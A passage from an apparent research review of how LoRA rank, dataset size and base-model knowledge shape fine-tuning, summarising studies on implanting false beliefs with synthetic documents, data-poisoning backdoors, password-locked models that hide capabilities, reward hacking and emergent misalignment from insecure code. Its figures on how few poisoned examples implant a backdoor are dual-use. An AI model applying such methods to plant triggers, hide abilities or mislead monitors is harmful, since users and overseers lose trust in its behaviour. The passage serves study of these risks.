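| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Distillation alone had already given the models much of their character. The last stage clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that self-description was the reason. Models that went through both stages also had more training, and no control group was trained on 12,000 more ordinary in-character replies instead. Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 self-descriptive texts and left varying that amount to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how many are needed.

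Across eight direct instructions to stop role-playing, the fully trained models also stayed in character more reliably on average than models given the persona in a prompt. The prompted models often went back to the usual assistant manner.

### How synthetic documents implant a belief

Synthetic-document fine-tuning uses much more data than most experiments on traits. *Believe It or Not* describes a typical procedure. Researchers first write several paragraphs about a world in which a false claim is true, including supporting evidence and likely consequences. A language model then proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, lists ideas for each kind, and writes and revises the documents.

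For each claim, the researchers trained an adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document and excluded it from the loss. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The variety of the documents seems to matter as well as their number, because training on paraphrases of the original description produced beliefs that carried over less well to new contexts.

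Other experiments have used fewer documents per claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for each of their 25 single-claim versions of Qwen3-8B. They don't specify in the main text whether this training was low-rank. They also trained a model to take its facts from the prompt, using only about 200 to 500 documents for each of thousands of claims. This model had the relevant claim in its prompt during both training and testing, so the smaller figure doesn't show that a few hundred documents can implant a lasting belief in the weights.

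In this experiment, returns diminished as the training data grew. Sutradhar and Roger tested the prompt-based model on claims it had not been trained on, and counted answers that treated the claim as true without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it only to 86%.

As a side effect, models trained to believe a single claim became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from fictional ones, although their scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics did not fall noticeably.

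### Testing the depth of a belief

A model might repeat a claim without using it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* therefore tests whether an implanted belief affects related tasks, withstands challenges and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to statements that contradict basic science.

One false claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how widely the belief affected other answers, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the claim, but baking temperature affects all of them. Models trained on synthetic documents usually gave answers consistent with the false claim. Models that had only received the claim in a prompt did so nearly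 as often.

When the researchers challenged the model, it often gave up beliefs from prompts but kept most beliefs from documents. In one challenge, they told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Some of the trained models tried to persuade their opponent, citing supporting details from the invented world.

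The same procedure worked much less well for implausible claims, so the number of documents did not determine the result. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In probes of the model's internal states, many of the plausible false claims looked like true statements, while claims that contradicted basic knowledge remained distinguishable from true ones. Repetition therefore seems insufficient to implant a belief that conflicts with much of what the model already knows.

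### A belief that did not change later learning

Passing these tests does not guarantee that a belief will influence what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning can develop emergent misalignment. Earlier work had shown that telling the model in its prompts throughout training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether an implanted belief would have the same effect as the prompt.

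Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They trained a rank-64 adapter for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, making one pass over these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. By the usual tests, the model then held the implanted belief. It spoke more favorably of reward hacking, applied this view to related tasks, defended it under pressure, and judged its own attempts to cheat less harshly.

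Jose and Stastny then gave the model programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The four runs from the model with the implanted belief scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. The belief did not protect the model and seemed to increase misalignment, whereas the instruction in the prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

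The adapter was probably large enough to store the documents. If it covered every layer, it had about 830 million trainable parameters and, at two bits each, could store about 1.7 billion bits. The documents contain 200 to 400 million bits, at one to two bits per token.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Two other factors may have contributed. The documents described ways to cheat, and the models trained on them learned to cheat sooner, which gave them more practice. These models were also somewhat more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, but only on one test, and the gap between the two groups remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

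Documents did influence later learning when they introduced a new association. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model expressed those views after it learned to cheat. They conclude that synthetic documents can add a connection more easily than override one. That would fit the results on implausible claims, but the two sets of documents also differed in subject, so more examples of each kind are needed to confirm their conclusion.

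## Experiments that vary the rank or compare low-rank with full fine-tuning

Even a rank-1 adapter can store far more information than a few dozen examples contain, so on capacity grounds alone, rank should make little difference to small fine-tunes. Experiments that vary the rank only partly support this. Some backdoors are implanted more reliably at higher ranks, while emergent misalignment from insecure code is more common at lower ones. In several of these experiments, the learning rate or the size of the training steps changed along with the rank, so the effect of rank itself is hard to isolate.

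### An adapter with 13 trainable numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math word problems by changing only 13 numbers. Ordinary LoRA can't be that small, because even at rank 1 it needs a column and a row for every matrix it adapts. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

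U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already present in W (the top two, in the main experiments). They stay fixed, as does each P, a small random matrix. Training changes only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on, whose effects depend on the random matrices drawn beforehand. Many weight matrices can share the same multipliers.

With reinforcement learning, the model solved 91% of the test problems after training 13 parameters and 95% after training 120. Supervised training reached 83% and 84% at those sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at every adapter size, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

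The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The reinforcement learning runs made three passes over 7,500 problems, sampling four answers per problem on each pass, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. A small fraction of that information was enough, because the adapter could not have stored more.

Morris and colleagues think supervised training does worse because it pushes the model to reproduce every token of a written solution, including wording irrelevant to the answer. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a tiny adapter can use its limited capacity to get the answer right. They also note that the results could change if supervised training used solutions the model had written itself, but they don't say in which direction.

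The size of the improvement from the 13 numbers is less clear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. But its results table, which takes its baselines from another group's work, lists 88.2% for the same model on the same test. On that baseline, the gain would be about three points, and the supervised runs would have made the model worse.

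Results on the harder tests are more consistent. Morris and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning, making three passes over 8,523 difficult math problems, and averaged its scores on six tests.

| Numbers trained | Average score | Share of the gain from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 6,272 | 53.8% | 91% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
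| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2% | 100% |

Such small updates can hardly have taught the model mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. That would make this another case of elicitation. The number of parameters needed depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a related model, training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models.

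All these runs used thousands of problems, so they show how small an adapter can be but not how few examples it needs. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning with a single training problem, and supervised training did so with about a thousand. It seems that both the adapter and the dataset can be very small when a model almost has a skill. But a higher rank doesn't make up for missing examples if the model lacks the skill. For example, raising the rank barely improved accuracy on new cases in the experiment on the rule 3x + 5y + 7.

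### A backdoor that needed a higher rank

The clearest case of rank helping an implanted behavior is Lelle's backdoor, which made a classifier mark hijacking attempts as benign when a technical citation preceded them. Lelle repeated the training on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 25 altered examples, three times at rank 8 and three times at rank 32.

| Rank | Scaling factor α/r | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
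|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank-16 figure comes from a single run. The gap is probably still real, because three rank-16 runs with only 24 altered examples averaged 94%, while the three rank-8 runs all fell between 51% and 55%.

The scaling factor doesn't explain the gap. Lelle kept α at 16 throughout, so every rank had the same expected first update. The factor was largest at rank 8, where the backdoor was weakest. Lelle also used the same learning rate and 200 training steps for every rank, so the rank-8 adapter may only have been slower and could have caught up with more training.

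Storage space does not explain the result either, since even a rank-8 adapter for this model has about 9 million numbers.

Rank and the number of examples could partly substitute for each other. At rank 16, 18 altered examples gave an average success rate of 46% and 19 gave 56%. Halving the rank to 8 therefore lowered the success rate about as much as removing six or seven of the 25 altered examples. It did not reduce performance on the main task, which had 546 clean examples. A low rank may mostly hurt patterns that appear in a small part of the data, but Lelle tested ranks 8 and 32 only with 25 altered examples or none, which is too few combinations to establish this.

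*Poison with Style* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. The attack trains a code-writing model to produce insecure code when the prompt contains a trigger. For one kind of security flaw, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the attack's success rate from 53.5% to 64.3%, and results for other flaws were similar. The researchers used the standard settings of a popular training program. If those settings raise α along with the rank, larger steps could account for some of the increase.

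### Backdoors and wrong labels

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, offer a theory of why a low rank might resist backdoors. It concerns how much a training step on one input changes the model's output for another. In a fully trained layer, this depends partly on the product xᵀx′, which measures how similar the two inputs look to that layer. In a layer with an adapter, the corresponding term is

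xᵀAᵀAx′

The adapter's output for inputs x and x′ depends only on Ax and Ax′, which are lists of r numbers each. At a low rank, two inputs that differ only in a trigger have fewer ways to differ in these numbers. Training on the triggered input then also tends to change the answer to the clean one, while training on clean examples counteracts that change.

The same blurring should make untargeted poisoning more harmful. In this attack, someone flips the labels of random training examples to make the model worse in general. If a low-rank adapter distinguishes inputs less finely, each wrong label should affect more of the correctly labeled inputs near it.

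Liang and colleagues tested both predictions on BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, using six yes-or-no classification tasks and ranks from 4 to 512. Backdoors became more effective as the rank rose. Flipped labels did the most damage at low ranks, and accuracy on one sentiment task dropped noticeably when the rank was below 16. Rank made little difference on clean data.

The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low ranks and a tenth of that for high ranks and full fine-tuning. A lower learning rate would normally weaken a backdoor, so this difference doesn't easily explain why backdoors worked better at high ranks. It could explain part of the result for flipped labels, because an adapter that learns faster may also fit more of the wrong labels.

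The theory also predicts that smaller starting values in A increase resistance to backdoors and reduce resistance to flipped labels. The experiments confirmed the effect on backdoors, but the starting values had hardly any effect on resistance to flipped labels. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the theory treats A as fixed, whereas it changes during training.

The difference between the methods nearly disappeared on a more recent model, Llama-3.2-3B. Liang and colleagues altered 2% of the training data to implant three backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests. The backdoors succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time with full fine-tuning, and 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% with LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 prompts, so the gaps would be six, four and two prompts.

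*PoisonForge* (2026) reports a much larger gap in the opposite direction. With ten altered examples (1% of the training set), attacks meant to bias a model's output on a particular task succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, although both methods learned the main task about equally well. The paper's explanation is that LoRA concentrates the update in a small space where a few altered examples keep their influence, while full fine-tuning dilutes that influence by spreading the update over all the weights.

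Other results in *PoisonForge* suggest that ten examples were close to the minimum for these attacks. Doubling the number to 20 raised the success rate in one setting from 4.8% to 28.6%. Computing the loss on the prompt as well as the reply cut the average rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. With so few examples, a model trained slightly less effectively could learn the main task but not the behavior in the altered examples. If Liang and colleagues used the whole Alpaca dataset, their 2% came to about 1,000 altered examples, probably enough for either method to approach its maximum success rate. The two papers may therefore disagree partly because they used such different numbers of altered examples.

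A trigger can also arise by accident, when a word occurs mostly with one label. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LoRA Users Beware* by deliberately inserting such words into training data. The paper's project page gives results for a rank-1 adapter trained on two-class data in which a single date token always appeared with one class. The model assigned 98.7% of 25,000 inputs to class 0 when the token was paired with class 0, and 98.0% to class 1 when it was paired with class 1. Without any inserted token, the model's predictions had split 56% to 44%.

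This result shows that rank 1 is ample for a one-word shortcut, but not how few examples are enough, because these adapters saw the misleading token throughout the training data. *LoRA Users Beware* also reports in its abstract that adapters with fewer resources are more vulnerable to aggressive attacks. Under lighter corruption, however, a higher rank makes the model rely more on the token. As with the results on flipped labels, no single rank is safest against every kind of bad data.

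### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

In an experiment on emergent misalignment, low-rank training had a larger effect than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with either a rank-32 adapter or full fine-tuning on the 6,000 insecure-code examples that Betley and colleagues had used. Each run made one pass over the data, or 750 steps. Another model then judged the trained models' answers to eight open questions unrelated to code.

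The instruction-tuned version gave coherent, misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Each figure combines four runs with 800 answers per run. The rates for the LoRA runs were 5.5%, 5.1%, 2.9% and 0.1%, so one of the four showed no effect. In control runs on secure code, no model exceeded 0.5%.

Part of the gap arises because full fine-tuning made the model answer in code even when the question had nothing to do with programming. In one run, 702 of the 800 answers were code, leaving few that could express a misaligned opinion. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned, compared with about 6% for a LoRA run. On this measure the gap is roughly fourfold instead of tenfold.

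Drake and Eberstadt also trained an adapter with the same program and learning rate as the full fine-tuning. The adapter still gave misaligned answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fully fine-tuned model, so the program and learning rate did not cause the difference.

In LoRA runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned answers fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one run per rank. Drake and Eberstadt had expected rank 1 to produce more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, but it did not at the lowest one. The table lists those runs in order of their final training loss.

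| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

In the last column, misalignment rises and then falls as the model fits its training data more closely. The rank-1 adapter with the lowest learning rate learned almost nothing and wrote no code. Every rank-64 adapter fitted the data better than every rank-1 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the trend as a dose effect, in which rank and learning rate together determine how far training goes.

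The scaling factor probably contributed to this. The experiments used a variant of LoRA that divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. If α stays the same, the expected first update grows with the square root of the rank, so it is eight times larger at rank 64 than at rank 1. Comparing ranks therefore also means comparing weaker with stronger training.

Full fine-tuning doesn't follow the same pattern. It ended with a training loss of about 0.20, close to that of the most misaligned rank-1 adapter, yet almost none of its answers were misaligned. The misalignment rate was at most 0.75% at all eight checkpoints tested, so misalignment didn't appear earlier and then fade. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore more convincing evidence that the method matters than the trend across ranks is.

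The effect of rank did not appear in the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. These results come from one run per rank at a single learning rate.

The content of the training data also mattered. With 7,049 examples of openly harmful medical advice, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. With good medical advice, the rate was 1% or less. In the experiments on removing refusals, 100 harmful examples also had nearly the same effect with both methods. Full fine-tuning seems to limit the spread of misbehavior only when the examples don't make the harm explicit.

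### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by what is easiest to learn. The model already represents a harmful persona internally, and such a persona is somewhat more likely to write insecure code, so adopting it lowers the training loss. When a method has limited capacity, adopting the persona fits the data using little of that capacity, and the persona then also appears in answers to unrelated questions. With more capacity, the model can learn the coding habit separately, so the persona no longer helps.

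To test this, they estimated a direction for the persona by comparing the model's internal states on misaligned and aligned answers. Before any fine-tuning, moving the model's states along this direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. Moving them along a random direction gave a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope for the persona direction was −0.004, which fits the idea that the persona had become redundant.

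But the slope for secure code was −0.37 before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit from moving in this direction therefore did not come from the security flaws, and the shortcut's advantage for insecure code was modest.

Interventions during training give stronger support. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise, the share of misaligned answers fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs. Blocking the persona direction during LoRA training reduced the share to 1.6% in one run, compared with 4.4% for a random direction, and two more runs gave similar results. The model still wrote insecure code at a similar rate with the persona direction blocked, so it could learn the habit without the persona.

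The openly harmful medical advice gave a different result. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on that data, average misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. They suggest that the persona was part of what the medical data taught, so training pushed harder toward it to compensate. They also propose that this data is already closer to broad misalignment, so fitting it produces misalignment whatever the capacity. They have no good direct measure of that closeness, which makes this part of the explanation hard to test.

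"Capacity" in this account must mean how varied a change the adapter can make, or how far training can move it in 750 steps, because the adapter has enough storage space for the data. A rank-1 adapter covering all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8 million numbers, which can store roughly 17 million bits at two bits each. Training cut each example off at 1,024 tokens, so 6,000 examples contain at most about 6 million tokens, or 6 million bits at one bit per token.

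The account also implies that higher ranks should learn the coding habit better, but the evidence for this is weak. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 10.3% of the rank-1 model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.2% of the rank-64 model's. Another measure of the habit was higher at rank 64 (5.4%) than at rank 1 (1.4%), but it was also 1.4% at rank 32.

### Whether the explanation fits backdoors

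If low-rank training favors broad changes that the model can already make, it should have more trouble with narrow, arbitrary ones. Lelle's backdoor fits this prediction. Nothing in the base model connects a citation of an internet standard with the label "benign", so the adapter had to build the connection without an existing persona to draw on. It did so only about half as reliably at rank 8 as at rank 16. The results on BERT-large also fit the prediction. The 13-number adapters are consistent with low-rank training favoring broad changes, since a few shared numbers could make a general change in how the model writes out its solutions.

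The results in *PoisonForge* are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A bias confined to one task looks like a narrow behavior, so full fine-tuning should have learned it at least as well as LoRA, but LoRA succeeded about nine times as often. Dilution might explain that result, but would not by itself explain why Lelle's backdoor became more reliable when the adapter had more parameters to spread the update over.

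The spurious tokens show that a rank-1 adapter can easily learn an arbitrary behavior if a single word predicts the label throughout the data. Ease of learning seems to depend on whether a simple change would lower the loss on much of the training data. A persona that makes insecure code more likely lowers the loss on all 6,000 of Drake and Eberstadt's examples, while Lelle's trigger did so on only 25 of 571.

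Researchers could separate these explanations by implanting the same backdoor at several ranks, training each adapter until it reaches the same success rate, and then testing it on phrases that resemble the trigger. If limited capacity favors broad solutions, the lower-rank adapters should respond to more of those phrases. If low rank only slows learning, adapters of every rank should respond to about the same phrases.

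## Experiments on what the base model already contains

Several results suggest that a few examples suffice when they bring out something the base model can already do. But most of those experiments did not first establish what the model could do. For example, when training on one short refusal restored a chat model's refusals, that success was the main evidence that the model still recognized harmful requests. In better tests, researchers hide a known ability and try to recover it, or change the base model's knowledge and repeat the same fine-tuning.

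### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about seven billion weights to answer well when a password surrounded the question, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was an innocuous sentence asking for careful reading. Since the locked model still did well with the password, the researchers knew it had the ability. They then used full fine-tuning to train it without the password on good answers, mostly from GPT-4.

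For tasks with long answers, such as programming and math, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorize. Choosing one letter out of four gives about two bits of information, while a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens.

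The researchers trained the model on the single demonstration at least 256 times, compared with ten times in the one-refusal repair. When they had fewer than 256 demonstrations, they tried totals of 256, 512 and 1,024 presentations and reported whichever gave the best average test results.

Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. This is good evidence that the examples brought out knowledge the model already had, because a model can't learn biology from questions about law. The transfer was nearly complete between branches of mathematics but more uneven between MMLU subjects.

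Recovery fell short in three situations:

- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong, left the locked model better than Llama 7B but well below its hidden level, however many the researchers used.
- On a task that involved explaining bugs in code, reference explanations did not restore full performance. The strong model's own explanations did, so the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference ones well.
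- Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly on math when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a very small model. It so rarely got a problem right that there was little to reward.

Pythia-1B also provides a rough comparison with a model that lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems (about 380 in the coding task), and it was still weak. Training on hundreds of good answers did not give the small model the ability that training on a single answer brought out in the larger model. A model as large as the latter that had never learned the task would be a fairer control.

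The lock may have been easy to break. On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly improved accuracy, even though those answers contained nothing worth learning. The researchers also trained toy models with 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned all the functions first and acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training and needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Two models can therefore have the same ability but need different numbers of examples to bring it out.

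### A persona feature in GPT-4o

Password-locking deliberately trains a hidden behavior into the model, whereas researchers studying emergent misalignment have looked for something already there. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each dataset. They don't specify in the main text whether the training was low-rank. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching datasets of secure code and good advice did not.

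The researchers examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the numbers a model computes at one layer into many features, each active on only some inputs. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text, so its 2.1 million features describe distinctions already present in the model before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after this fine-tuning and tested what each one did.

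The researchers call the most influential feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the internal states of the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. In both cases, the researchers kept the intervention weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

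The same feature had this effect in models trained on different subjects, and its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the researchers examined. These results are more informative than the discovery of one such feature among 1,000 candidates, which is not very surprising because the researchers were searching for it.

A model that already has the feature may still need many harmful examples to become misaligned. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples) or when 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). The correct examples in each mixture presumably counteracted some of the effect. The feature became more active with only 300 harmful examples, while the misalignment score was still zero.

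Emergent misalignment can occur without damage to a model's refusal training. Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning causes it by damaging safety training and exposing whatever lay beneath. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on their misalignment test, mostly because of a few specific faults, but it was not broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the harmful datasets, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

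The result was different with reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it generates its own training data. They add that if a signal as weak as a reward can produce broad misalignment, the model may already have had some representation of it.

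In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that all misaligned models share a single persona. For each misaligned model, they compared internal states on harmful and harmless answers to extract a "misalignment direction". In Olmo-3.1-32B, the medical-advice and financial-advice models had very similar directions (0.77, where 1 is identical), but the directions of the medical-advice and insecure-code models were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

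These findings conflict with those on GPT-4o, where one feature affected both models trained on code and models trained on advice. Both results could be correct, since the models and methods differ. A direction computed from the average difference between answers may also include the format of the training data, not only the harm.

### Changing what the base model knows

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed what the base model contained rather than inferring it. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviors, and wrote 1,000 documents about each character in forms such as encyclopedia entries and news articles. They then fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B for one pass on one character's documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

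The researchers then trained a rank-64 adapter for one pass over 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviors. They gave the same adapter training to a model that had not been trained on the documents. Neither the documents alone nor the adapter alone produced the second behavior in any test answer. With both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model.

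One character, Quanquer, is interested in quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. A model was first trained on text about Quanquer, then trained to name quantum computing as its favorite field. It began to describe conquest as its goal, although the second round of training never mentioned conquest.

The table gives further results for Qwen3.5-9B. All the percentages are for a behavior that the adapter training or the prompt did not mention.

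| Character | Behavior trained | Second behavior | Second behavior after training on a similar alternative | Second behavior after prompting for the first | First behavior after training on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | prefers owls | prefers acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% | 100% |
| Quanquer | likes quantum computing | wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% | 97% |
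| Ducky | explains science like a rubber duck | discourages friendships | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (a teacher) | 45% | 0% |

The alternatives show that not all fine-tuning produced the second behavior. With the intended behavior, this model's rates were 49% to 93%. For Acaciawl, the documents may have contributed directly to this selectivity, because their writing instructions stated that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The descriptions of the other two characters contained no such rule, yet the results were just as selective.

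Hahm and colleagues also tested chains of links by adding documents that paired each character's second behavior with a third, without naming the character. Training on the first behavior then produced the third in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document described the two together.

The Ducky failure shows that a link need not work in both directions. The answers discouraging friendships had an ordinary, serious style, and the researchers suggest that training on them may have worked against the rubber-duck voice. If so, the examples overrode part of what the documents had established.

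This is the clearest evidence that the same low-rank training can have different effects depending on what the base model has learned. In the toy calculation with nine examples, that earlier learning would correspond to raising the starting odds of a behavior without making the behavior visible. But Hahm and colleagues always used 1,000 examples, and the behavior they directly trained appeared with or without the documents, so their experiment doesn't show whether the documents reduced the number of examples needed. The spread they report covers variation across repeated samples from the trained models, not across repeated training runs.

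### Model size

If fine-tuning selects from what a model has already learned, larger models might respond more strongly, since they have usually learned more. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained rank-32 adapters on the open models for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code, and did the same with secure code. OpenAI has not disclosed its fine-tuning method for GPT-4o.

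Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure-code version scored below the secure-code version in two training runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
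| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |

GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38. The five open models not shown had no significant increase in misalignment. The correlation between model size and the gap was 0.67 across all 13 models and 0.90 across the 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead of code.

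The models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation with code, so there may be a threshold rather than a steady trend. GPT-4o is counted among the largest models based on an outside estimate of its size. GPT-OSS-20B became less misaligned after insecure code than after secure code, but the difference was not significant in either run. Model families also differ in their training data, and 13 models are too few to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of size.

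The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters, but the average gap was twice as large in the one that had been through assistant training, so size is not the only factor. Drake and Eberstadt found some misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B using a different test, so a very large model is not necessary.

Larger models may also learn faster. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the insecure coding habit after eight of about 40 steps, so it spent most of the run training on a task it had nearly mastered. If misalignment comes from that extra training, a model that learns faster will be more misaligned by the end, whatever personas it contains. Lelle's comparison of two sizes of Qwen has the same ambiguity.

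### Training length and the model's earlier tendencies

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints about every five steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, this checkpoint came after 8 to 36 steps, or 1,024 to 4,608 examples. By then the model had learned 93% of the coding habit on average, so stopping there would have avoided the detectable misalignment with little loss in task performance.

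For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were unavailable, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default kept 97.7% of the task performance and cut the alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56.

This order fits poorly with the idea that a harmful persona is a shortcut to writing insecure code, since a shortcut should appear before the full solution or along with it. However, a significance test can miss a small early rise, and in GPT-4o the persona feature grew more active before any misaligned answers appeared. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, on average 39% of the way through learning the task. The bad advice was itself close to what the test measured.

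In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual relationship, with answers in most cases becoming steadily more harmful as training loss fell. They used LoRA throughout, mostly on two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They also trained on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well with less misalignment. When tested on at least 200 questions, no run was less misaligned than a higher-loss run by more than about four points out of 100.

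That pattern does not hold when the rank changes. In the Qwen2.5-32B comparison of ranks, the adapters that fitted the insecure code best were among the least misaligned. Training loss seems to be a useful guide to misalignment only when the runs being compared are otherwise similar.

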